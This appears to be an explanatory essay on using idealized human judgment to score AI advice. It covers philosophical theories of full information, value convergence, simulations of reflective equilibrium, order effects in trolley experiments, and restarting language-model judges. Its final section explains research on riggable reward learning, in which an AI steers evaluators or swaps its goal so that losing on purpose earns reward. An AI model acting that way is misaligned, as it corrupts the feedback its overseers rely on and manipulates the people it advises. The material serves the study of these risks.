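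This is a good reason to inform an adviser, but it doesn't give her a single endpoint. Sobel acknowledges that he is not answering every objection to full-information theories, and he leaves open his own earlier objection about first kisses. He also grants that idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast accurately. The justification also doesn't cover every kind of improvement. It supports telling the woman what the town and the capital are like, but not removing her desire to impress her classmates, because losing that desire would teach her nothing about either place.

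### Whether the adviser speaks for the person she advises

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. The chooser would become a different person in each, with different loves, aversions and pleasures. An adviser who knows what both lives are like must still have some character, which affects how each life seems to her. If she could have had any of several characters, there are several possible advisers, and they may disagree. If she has no particular character, it is unclear how she could prefer one life to another.

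Rosati also disputes the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, reports her view that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed adviser might care about quite different things. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu describes Rosati's related argument that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. The woman in the example has an ideal of not caring what her classmates think, which conflicts with one of her current motives.

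The objection about authority would stand even if every procedure produced the same adviser. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser would take them into account. This strengthens the adviser's claim to speak for the woman, but someone must also choose how much weight her ideal gets. The adviser would recommend the town if the ideal is strong enough to remove her desire to impress her classmates, and the capital if it counts for little.

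Sobel gives a more everyday answer to the worry that idealized desires are alien to the person who has to live by them. Visitors to a city ask residents where to eat, and usually don't feel that the residents are imposing foreign tastes on them. A person can also accept that she would like butter pecan ice cream before she has any desire for it. This answer is convincing when she can soon try the ice cream, but less convincing when the adviser's tastes come from many lives she will never live.

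Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories should be rejected, and attributes their lasting appeal to two intuitions. One is that a person's good should be able to motivate her, and the other is that she can be wrong about what it is. These are hard to satisfy together because an adviser who learns more can correct more of the person's mistakes, but the resulting advice is less certain to motivate her as she is now.

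### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith criticizes the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after an idealizing procedure. He is sympathetic to it, but sees problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Choosing the procedure leads to circularity. If the woman chooses it by her present attitudes, her opinions about procedures become the only ones she can't be wrong about, and those attitudes may conflict. She could instead use the procedure her idealized self would choose, but she would already need a procedure to produce that idealized self, just as a group can't use the best voting rule to settle a disagreement about which voting rule is best.

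She might require only that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it. Carlsmith replies that this test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for having, as they see it, discovered the truth.

The circularity argument shows that self-approval can't single out one correct procedure. This leaves the endpoint undetermined only if the remaining procedures produce different judgments. An idealized self's approval of how she was formed is also poor evidence that she should be trusted.

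Yudkowsky proposes starting with a procedure that is good enough and using it to work out which procedure people would prefer. This gives the AI something definite to run, so it escapes the circle in practice. But he admits that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. Even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the result. He can accept this as long as every outcome would be good to live in.

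He therefore gives up the idea of a unique endpoint, but someone still has to judge whether the outcome is a good place to live. A Last Judge with a veto could do this by present standards. But Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including interracial marriage, so such a veto could block moral progress. Without a veto, people would have to trust the procedure before seeing where it leads.

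The problem of indeterminacy is that full information may not resolve conflicts between a person's values. Carlsmith argues that if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, she won't be able to from all of them. She will still have to decide how to trade off competing desires, and her decisions may depend on what she read first or even on the weather. Carlsmith presents this as a serious possibility but doesn't claim to have proved it. If he is right, there is no single endpoint, although the possible endpoints could still have much in common.

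Passivity is a problem of authority and would remain even if every procedure reached the same endpoint. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors, for reasons ordinary Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

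Ordinary Joe may know that he would agree with galaxy Joe after the same transformation. Carlsmith thinks this is one more fact about Joe, who still has to decide how to respond to it. He believes that people partly create their values by making such decisions, and that someone who only tries to obey an idealized self never creates values this way. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

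A defender of idealization can reply that making a decision yourself doesn't make it any better if you made it in ignorance. Carlsmith partly agrees, and would treat idealized selves as advisers. He would readily listen to a version of himself who had seen the whole world but was not much smarter than he is, but he would trust advisers less as they became harder to understand. A developer who accepts this view can use an idealized judgment as evidence of how good some advice was, but not as the definition of the right score.

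### If there is a right answer to find

Moral realists believe that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them, which gives them an answer to circularity and indeterminacy. On their view, improving an evaluator makes its judgments more accurate without changing what they are about. A good procedure is one that leads to true judgments, whoever approves of it. Evaluators with different starting points have a reason to converge, because they are all trying to find out the same thing, and enough of the right information would determine the answer.

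If moral realism is true, idealized judgment has a unique endpoint in principle, but developers would still have to work out which procedure would reach it. They can check a weather forecast against the weather, but they have no similar check for moral judgments. They could favor habits of thought that work in science, such as a preference for simple theories, but they would need some reason to expect moral truths to be simple too.

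In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They call this convergence unlikely but don't estimate its probability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if realism is true. But they expect that the correct moral view would strike most people as strange, and perhaps alien. People might then avoid learning it, or accept it without acting on it. This matters less to someone who only needs a target, because evaluators can agree in their judgments without living by them. But a true judgment may still have little practical authority. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects he would spend the money differently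 after countless years of reflection.

According to the essay, there is little reason to expect convergence without realism. If people choose their own idealizing procedures, these can differ in how they resolve contradictions, how much weight they give simplicity over intuition, and how far they are allowed to take someone from her starting point. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and wanted as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

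Present agreement about values isn't strong evidence that people would still agree after long reflection. People with very different values agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to move far apart, even if reflection is leading them in different directions. Advanced AI could let each person run billions of long reflections, which would correct many factual mistakes but might also increase their disagreement about values.

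Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another even if AI systems and aliens would not. Its essay argues that shared human preferences are too weak to determine one precise set of values, so any convergence would probably have to come from something that also attracts other kinds of minds, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct view. This counts against relying on shared human nature to give Yudkowsky's procedure a single endpoint. Yudkowsky himself thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find.

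However, the essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small disagreement about values could mean losing most of it. Personal advice doesn't require such close agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can still agree that an assistant should have mentioned the floods. The case against convergence is therefore strongest for an AI with enough power to reshape the world, the kind that Yudkowsky had in mind.

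### When partial agreement is enough

Carlsmith expects that his idealized selves would disagree about many things, but doubts that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. If almost all of them reject a choice, he has good reason to think it would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's proposal, as defined in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, also relies on broad agreement. The AI does what people would want only to the extent that most of them, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else.

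The two definitions can rank some options the same way even when they differ on others. Suppose the assistant had recommended that the woman move to a noisy port with few jobs, which deserves 0.2 for quiet and 0.2 for career prospects. The port scores 0.2 however she weights the two, so it ranks below both the town and the capital under either definition. The definitions differ only on whether the town is better than the capital, but that may be the only question she needed help with.

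On this reply, there is no unique endpoint, and one is not always necessary. How much agreement remains depends on which procedures the developer counts as reasonable. If he included one that made the woman love noise, the port might win after all. He therefore faces the circularity problem again, but in a milder form, because ruling out brainwashing is easier than identifying the best way to reflect.

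Forethought considers bargaining more promising than widespread convergence. Suppose most people want a pleasant world by common-sense standards, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. People who value the same resources in different ways would gain much less from trade, and either side might use threats to extract concessions.

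A developer could imagine a similar bargain between the woman's possible idealized selves. But he would have to decide how much bargaining power each self had and what would happen if they failed to agree, and the result would depend on those choices. The selves might also have little to trade, since she can live in only one place at a time.

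## Whether different routes of reflection end in the same place

Philosophers disagree about whether long reflection would lead a person to one answer. A developer can test part of this question by starting several reflections from the same point, sending each along a different route and measuring how far apart they finish.

### Comparing routes from one starting point

If a developer could copy the woman on the coast as she was on the day she received the advice, he could give each copy the same facts, old cases and arguments in a different order. Each copy would then score the advice twice, a few days apart. The difference between a copy's two scores is noise. If scores differ between copies by more than noise can explain, the endpoint depends on the route.

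Suppose that four copies give these final ratings:

| Route | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The four averages have a variance of 0.033. The error variance of a single rating, estimated from the paired ratings, is 0.0027, so noise adds only about 0.001 to the variance of an average of two. The remaining 0.032 comes from differences between the routes and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18. A developer who had seen only route A would not know that the advice could have ended at 0.40.

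Two processes from the discussion of the convergence theorem help to show how large this is. Pólya's urn settles on a share of red that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the variance between routes is 1/12, or about 0.083. Copies who all estimate the bias of the same coin approach the same number, so the variance between them falls to zero. The difference shows up early. For a fair coin and an urn, the variance between routes is:

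| Steps so far | Urn | Estimates of one fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.0002 |

These copies of the observer each see their own coin flips. If the developer gave them all the same hundred flips in different orders, their estimates would match exactly, because each estimate depends only on the number of heads.

No test on a single record could separate these two processes. In both, the expected squared changes along a record add up to 1/12 (for the coin, averaged over its possible biases). In the urn, all of that movement becomes disagreement between copies, whereas with the coin the copies converge on the same value. So for scores without drift, the developer can divide the variance between routes by the average total squared change along a route, after subtracting noise from both. This ratio is 1 for the urn and 0 for learning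 about a shared fact.

Routes can diverge more than they do in the original urn. In the variant where the new ball takes the majority color of three draws, an urn that starts with equal numbers of red and blue balls is equally likely to end up all red or all blue. The variance between routes is then 0.25, the largest possible on this scale.

Four routes are too few to place the woman's result between these benchmarks. If endpoints are roughly normally distributed, a variance of 0.033 from four routes has a 95 percent interval from 0.011 to well above the urn's 0.083. Thirty routes with the same variance would narrow the interval to about 0.02 to 0.06, which would exclude the urn's value.

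Copies that follow the same order can also end in different places. Suppose the woman reads each ambiguous case as favoring the move with a probability equal to her current score, and gives every reading the same weight. Her score then behaves exactly like the urn, and the copies end in different places by chance alone. To distinguish the effect of chance from the effect of order, the developer has to run at least two copies through each order. If either one changes where the copies end, reflection has no single fixed endpoint.

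Zero variance between routes does not show that the endpoint is right, because copies of the evaluator will also agree if they all ignore the arguments or share a blind spot.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can copy the woman, and she can't forget the arguments she heard in one order before hearing them in another. Researchers use three substitutes for copying, and each leaves out something that copying would show.

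The simplest test is to randomly assign many similar people to different orders of reflection. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their average scores must come from the order or from chance. But the comparison shows only the average effect. If one order raises half the people's scores by 0.2 relative to another order and lowers the other half's by 0.2, the averages will be equal even though every person's endpoint depends on the route. The spread of scores within each group can't isolate these individual effects, because it also includes lasting differences between people.

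Another approach is to divide people at random into groups whose members influence one another, and let each group develop separately. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the starting averages of groups of a hundred will have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The groups therefore start out nearly identical, and a later difference of 0.3 between them would have to come from their separate histories. This shows whether a community's opinion depends on its route, but not whether a member's opinion would have depended as much on her own route if she had thought alone.

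A developer can restart a simulated evaluator from exactly the same starting point any number of times. The full test is possible only in simulation, but the result applies to the simulation and not necessarily to people, who may reflect by different rules. A simulation simple enough to run thousands of times also leaves out most of what a person would think about.

### Reflective equilibrium

The most detailed simulations use *reflective equilibrium*, a method that many philosophers already follow. As *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes it, a person starts with her views on a subject and tries to capture them in a few principles. Where the principles and views conflict, she adjusts one or the other, and goes back and forth until they fit. John Rawls named the method, and the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman.

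Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) turns this description into rules that a computer can follow. Its simulated agent has *commitments*, which are the sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles. Any sentence can serve as a principle. The program specifies which sentences imply which others.

The main example uses seven sentences without any content, but we can supply some. Let two of them be principles about moving house. The quiet principle holds that a move is good if it makes life quieter and bad if it makes life noisier. The career principle says the same about better and worse jobs. The other five sentences each call a particular move good:

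| Move | Quiet principle | Career principle |
|---|---|---|
| A retired couple moves to a quiet island | good | no verdict |
| A lawyer gives up a fine job for a village | good | bad |
| A teacher finds a better job in a quieter town | good | good |
| A nurse takes a better job in a noisy city | bad | good |
| A clerk takes a better job on an equally noisy street | no verdict | good |

The agent starts by calling all five moves good. Neither principle can account for all her verdicts, and she can't hold both because they contradict each other about the lawyer and the nurse.

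The program scores each combination of commitments and theory by

Z = 0.35·A + 0.55·S + 0.10·F

A measures how well the theory fits her current commitments. It equals 1 − (d/7)², where d increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but she has no view on. S is higher for theories that imply many sentences from few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences they imply, including the principles themselves. F measures how closely she has kept to her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (g/7)², where g is the number of those commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

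First, the agent looks for the best theory. The career principle alone contradicts her verdict on the lawyer and says nothing about the couple. She also has no view yet on either general principle, so d is 2.6 and Z is 0.952. If she adds the verdict on the couple as a second principle, d falls to 1.6. The theory is now less simple, but Z rises to 0.970, and no other theory does better. The run then continues as follows:

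| Step | Change | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She adopts the career principle, with the verdict on the couple as a second principle | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts everything this theory implies, and now calls the lawyer's move bad | 0.987 |
| 3 | She removes the couple from her theory, which makes it simpler | 0.991 |
| 4 | She gives up her verdict on the couple, which the theory no longer supports | 0.992 |

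After that, no revision of the theory or the commitments would raise Z, so the run stops. The agent has one principle and five consistent commitments that follow from it.

But in step 1, the quiet principle combined with the verdict on the clerk would also have scored 0.970. The program breaks such ties at random. If it had picked the other theory, the agent would have ended with the quiet principle, also at 0.992, and would have praised the lawyer and criticized the nurse. Two agents with the same starting views, arguments and standards for a good theory can therefore reach opposite verdicts that are equally well supported. Thinking longer won't resolve the disagreement, because neither agent sees anything to improve.

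A small change in the starting point removes the tie. If the agent begins by calling the nurse's move bad and the other four good, every run ends with the quiet principle. The verdict on the nurse then determines the other four, including the one on the lawyer, which the agent might have considered unrelated.

### How often simulated reflection converges

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run in their model stops. The program never lowers Z, and it keeps its present state when nothing beats it, so a run can't return to a state it has left. The number of possible states is also finite. Like Doob's theorem for martingales, this guarantees that each route settles, but not that they all settle in the same place.

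They also checked how often the runs reach the best possible state, meaning a combination that no other could beat. Across 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95 percent of the runs did. When they kept the initial commitments of their examples but varied the weights at random 500 times, 88 percent did. Both endpoints in the example above pass this check, so a high success rate doesn't imply a unique endpoint.

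In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the model to measure uniqueness directly. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments among seven sentences and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments. The program followed every way of breaking ties. Of these 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one *full equilibrium*, a state that has the highest possible Z and whose commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

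The agent could reach only one full equilibrium from 10,440 of those starting points, or 77 percent. From the other 23 percent, she could reach several, depending on the random choices. Of these simulations, this one comes closest to the test with copies, and it suggests that route dependence is common even when agents share every fact and standard.

Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium available, and in 648 of these pairs (27 percent) both agents had the same one. With four other settings of the weights, this share ranged from 15 to 34 percent. The share of starting points with a single full equilibrium varied less, from 77 to 83 percent across all five settings.

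Still, reflection brought the agents closer together. The two agents in a pair could combine their commitments without contradiction only 7 percent of the time at the start, but 31 percent of the time at the end. Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments on each of 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different endpoints.

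Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything, and Freivogel replies mainly by pointing to the drop from 870 to 22. But in all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another. So an agent who knew only that she would reach a full equilibrium, and not where she would start, could not predict any of her final verdicts with certainty.

Much of the agreement comes from the preference for simple theories. When Freivogel gave simplicity and scope a weight of 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18 percent at the start to 57 percent at the end. With a weight of 0.10, and more weight on faithfulness, it rose only from 13 to 23 percent. There are few simple theories, so agents who insist on one are more likely to choose the same one. A developer would need a reason to think good values are simple before treating this agreement as evidence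 of a right answer.

The simulations probably understate how much the route matters. Freivogel counts only full equilibria, arguing that critics shouldn't blame the method for imperfect results, but nearly half of the starting points led to no full equilibrium. A developer would have to work with whatever endpoint the evaluators reached. The simulated agent also compares every possible theory at each step, so the order of cases and arguments can't affect her, and her result depends on the route only when theories tie. People take up cases one at a time, so the order could affect them. Freivogel points out that a realistic application can involve more than a hundred sentences, which leaves room for many more ties.

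On the other hand, his agents never learn that others disagree with them. He suggests that people who discover they have reached different equilibria should take this as a reason to keep revising. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, give some reason to doubt that this would lead to agreement. They modeled a community in which each agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, and placed many constraints on how the agents deliberate. The community still rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

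All of these agents reflect thoroughly by the standards of their model, but they have no experiences and nothing at stake. The results show that careful and consistent reasoning does not guarantee a single endpoint, but they can't be used to estimate how often people would reach different ones.

### The order in which people meet cases

The best-known experiments on whether the order of cases affects people's moral judgments use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the person.

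In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such pairs in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch about the same. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it and then condemn Push, so only about half rated the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

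The researchers then asked about a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, and 46 percent if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to influence answers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialized or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

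Order effects would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium. A person who adjusts her principles to fit her verdicts, as the method recommends, might adopt a principle only because of the order in which she considered the cases, and then apply it to later ones. The order of the first few cases could then determine where she ends up, as early draws do in Pólya's urn.

However, the effect on principles did not reappear in a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), which had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 12 points in one direction to 6 in the other,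 so an effect of 16 points in the original direction looks unlikely for this group as a whole. But the design had changed, and only 66 of the philosophers were both in conditions close to the original and unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind, which is too few for a direct comparison.

The order of the cases did affect verdicts again. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share of people who rated Push and Switch equally was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. The average rating of Push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

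If we convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 to match the urn, the one-point difference becomes 0.17, and the two orders produce a variance between routes of about 0.007, one twelfth of the urn's 0.083. The true variance for individuals is probably higher, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the averages and the study varied the order of only two cases. The order of a hundred cases could matter more, or early effects could fade as people met more cases.

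Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to reduce the order effect by encouraging reflection. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49, but the order affected them just as much. It affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand, at least as much as it affected other philosophers.

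Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, philosophers chose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options gave the number of people who would die, 79 percent chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when the options gave the equivalent number who would be saved. A route of reflection therefore includes the wording of the cases as well as their order.

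Many participants had thought about these questions for years, but the experiments show that question order can still affect the answers they give in a minute or two. No one asked the participants again a month later, so the experiments don't show whether their considered views changed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they still wouldn't expect the philosophers who have written most about these cases to reverse their views because of the order in a questionnaire.

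In a comment under Schwitzgebel's article, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests there may be a slower effect, in which philosophers share an intuition about one family of trolley cases because of the version their profession happened to meet first. Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. This evidence comes closer to considered values than any of the questionnaire results. But authors choose the order of their cases, so a paper's order may reflect its conclusion or differ from the order in which its author first met the cases.

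Another commenter asked what would happen if philosophers first learned about order effects and then reconsidered. Schwitzgebel thought this could reduce the effect, or strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if the answers stabilized, they might do so in a way unrelated to the moral truth.

### Groups that start alike

People rarely reflect alone, and other people's opinions can send a whole group along a different route. To test this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 participants download songs they had never heard of. Some participants saw what earlier ones had chosen, and others did not. The researchers ran parallel markets so they could watch the same songs start again with new audiences.

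When participants could influence one another more strongly, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. A lead gained by chance could attract further downloads, much as in Pólya's urn. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Judgments could depend on their routes in the same uneven way. Groups of evaluators might all reject an assistant that hides flood warnings, yet disagree about whether it should recommend the town or the capital. Some endpoints may be fixed even if others are not, and a single figure for the variance between routes would obscure this, so a developer should calculate the variance separately for each piece of advice.

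In the music experiment, people made quick choices with almost nothing at stake. Nobody had to defend a download, and following the crowd is a reasonable way to find something to listen to. A download also isn't a judgment of how good a song is, since someone may try a popular song, dislike it and still add to its popularity. So the results show how a group's choices can diverge, but not that its members came to value different things.

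An experiment to test considered values would have to last much longer. The developer could assign several hundred people at random to separate groups, give every group the same cases and facts, and let the groups discuss them for months. Members would then score new cases alone, without seeing what the others thought, and again some weeks later. If the groups still differed, the discussions would have changed their members' judgments in a way that a wish to fit in does not fully explain.

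### Restarting a language model

Developers who use a language model as a judge can run the test with exact copies of the model. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, is a small example. The same model, answering the same questions, ended with very different accuracy depending on whether its sequence began with answers it had given independently, so the endpoint depended on the first few steps.

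The developer can't measure accuracy on questions about values, so he has to rely on the variance between runs. He could put twenty arguments about a piece of advice into thirty random orders, run each order several times from a fresh start, and collect the final scores. Suppose runs with the same order have a variance of 0.010, and the variance across all runs is 0.030. Chance then accounts for 0.010 and the order of the arguments for 0.020. He should leave the model's random sampling at the setting he will use in practice. If he turns it off, repeated runs of one order may come out identical, and chance will seem to contribute nothing.

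If a model gives the same score on every route, this supports using it as a consistent judge, but it is weak evidence about people. The model has read many moral arguments and their conclusions, so it may go straight to a familiar conclusion whatever order the arguments come in, without reflecting in anything like the way the woman on the coast would over five years. The developer can make this less likely by using cases that no one has written about, and can test for it by checking whether the final score changes when he replaces one of the arguments with a better one. If it doesn't, the runs may agree only because the model ignored the arguments.

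## Whether the AI can steer the judgment it is scored by

An evaluator's final judgment can depend on which cases she meets first and whom she talks to. If she is also in regular contact with an AI, its behavior can affect her judgment too, and some of the judgments she might reach would give the AI higher scores than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an AI can gain by changing what it is scored on.

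An AI can learn what people want while already acting on what it has learned. Developers more often separate the two steps, first fitting scores to people's choices and then training the AI to score highly. But when developers train a new version of an assistant on ratings from people who used the previous one, the previous version has already had a chance to influence those ratings.

### A child who asks a parent

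Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and will ask one parent, whose answer settles the question. The child stands for an AI, and the parent's answer selects its *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to every complete course of events. Doing well is easier as a banker, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child wants the most reward possible under whichever function the answer selects.

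Each parent may answer "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds. The child's probabilities for these worlds determine whether asking is a way of learning or of choosing.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the AI can only discover which reward function is right, and its actions have no effect on which one that is. Let p(R | h) be the probability that the process gives to reward function R after the complete history h of the AI's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule q, which assigns reward functions to worlds without regard to what the AI does, such that

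p(R | h) = Σ q(R | w) · P(w | h)

where the sum runs over all worlds w. The history then matters only as evidence about which world is the actual one.

A process is *unriggable* if the AI can't change its expected result. More precisely, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by p(R | h). The process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy (rule for choosing actions) the AI might follow. Otherwise, it is *riggable*.

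Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Averaged over all the histories that might follow, P(w | h) equals the AI's present probability for world w, and no choice of actions can change that. The converse can fail, as we can see by giving the child three different sets of beliefs:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
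|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In the first case, the right career is the one both parents favor. Asking either of them reveals it.

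In the second case, no rule q can work. Suppose the mother says "banker". The father's answer is still unknown, so the child gives equal probability to the world where both parents favor banking and the world where only the mother does. The process now gives the banker's reward function probability 1, so q must do the same in both worlds. But if the child had asked the father instead and he had said "doctor", the same reasoning would require q to give the doctor's function probability 1 in every world where he says so, including the one where only the mother favors banking. q can't give both functions probability 1 in that world.

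In the third case, the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1, so the child asks the mother, who will choose banking.

The procedure is the same in all three cases, and only the child's beliefs differ. A developer therefore can't tell from a feedback scheme's rules alone whether it is riggable. The developer also has to know how well the AI can predict its evaluators, because an AI that can't tell two evaluators apart has no way to pick the more favorable one.

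### A martingale without a fixed target

In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale whatever the AI does, but there may still be no fixed target, as in Pólya's urn.

Suppose the assistant suggests that the woman on the coast discuss her move with one of two friends. As far as the assistant can tell, each friend is equally likely to convince her that the advice deserves 0.9 or 0.5, so her expected score is 0.7 whichever friend it suggests. But if one friend would have brought her to 0.9 and the other to 0.5, the assistant's suggestion determines her score, and neither score was already fixed for her to discover.

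A test for drift can also miss rigging. If everyone knows that the child will ask the mother and that she will say "banker", the expected reward function is the banker's from beginning to end, so it passes any test for drift. In general, once an AI's policy is fixed and known, the best forecast of the final score is a martingale by the tower property. Rigging is a difference between policies, so a developer with a record from only one policy has nothing to compare it with. Steering doesn't have to cause drift, though it can, for instance if an assistant gradually wins over a reluctant user.

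Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an AI can reverse its goal without changing the average. A coin flip decides which side the AI plays. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward is 1 when black wins. Before the flip, the AI can swap the two reward functions. If it does, it still plays the side the coin assigns but gets its reward when the other side wins.

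The process is unriggable, because the probability that the AI's goal is a win for white is 1/2 with or without the swap. But the AI has a strong reason to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Ignoring draws, an AI facing an equally strong opponent who is trying to win can expect a reward of 0.5 if it plays normally and nearly 1 after the swap.

The average doesn't reflect this because it leaves out which goal occurs in which circumstances. The designers wanted the AI to aim for a white win when it plays white. After the swap, the AI's goal doesn't match its side in any game, yet each goal remains equally common overall.

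### When an unriggable process can be replaced

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history and keeps the probabilities of the AI's observations the same. The construction may require a larger set of possible worlds, but the set of all deterministic worlds is always large enough.

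This equivalence holds only for averages. When the two parents answer independently, the replacement assigns these reward functions:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| banker | doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| doctor | banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| doctor | doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

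If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely, and their average equals the banker's reward function. The replacement therefore agrees with the original after any answer the child might hear. It also has a fixed target in every world, but nobody in the story asked for that target. Neither parent wants half of a doctor's reward to count against a child who goes into banking.

The replacement doesn't improve the AI's behavior either. Two processes with the same expected reward function have the same best policy, so a chess-playing AI would still swap its goal and lose on purpose under the uninfluenceable replacement. Even if a developer uses the theorem to redescribe an unriggable process as learning about a fixed world, the AI may not be learning what the evaluator wanted.

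### Pointless questions and questions avoided

A riggable process can lead an AI to do worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. The mother will say "banker", which is worth 10 points, and the father will say "doctor", which is worth 1. Asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows. For any given career, asking the father is better, since a banker would get 10 rather than 9 and a doctor 1 rather than 0. But the choice of parent also determines the career, so the child asks the mother and gets 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

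Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy in an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. In any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy does.

They also tested the parent example in a grid of twelve squares. The AI starts one square from the father and two from the mother. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the AI asks neither parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two.

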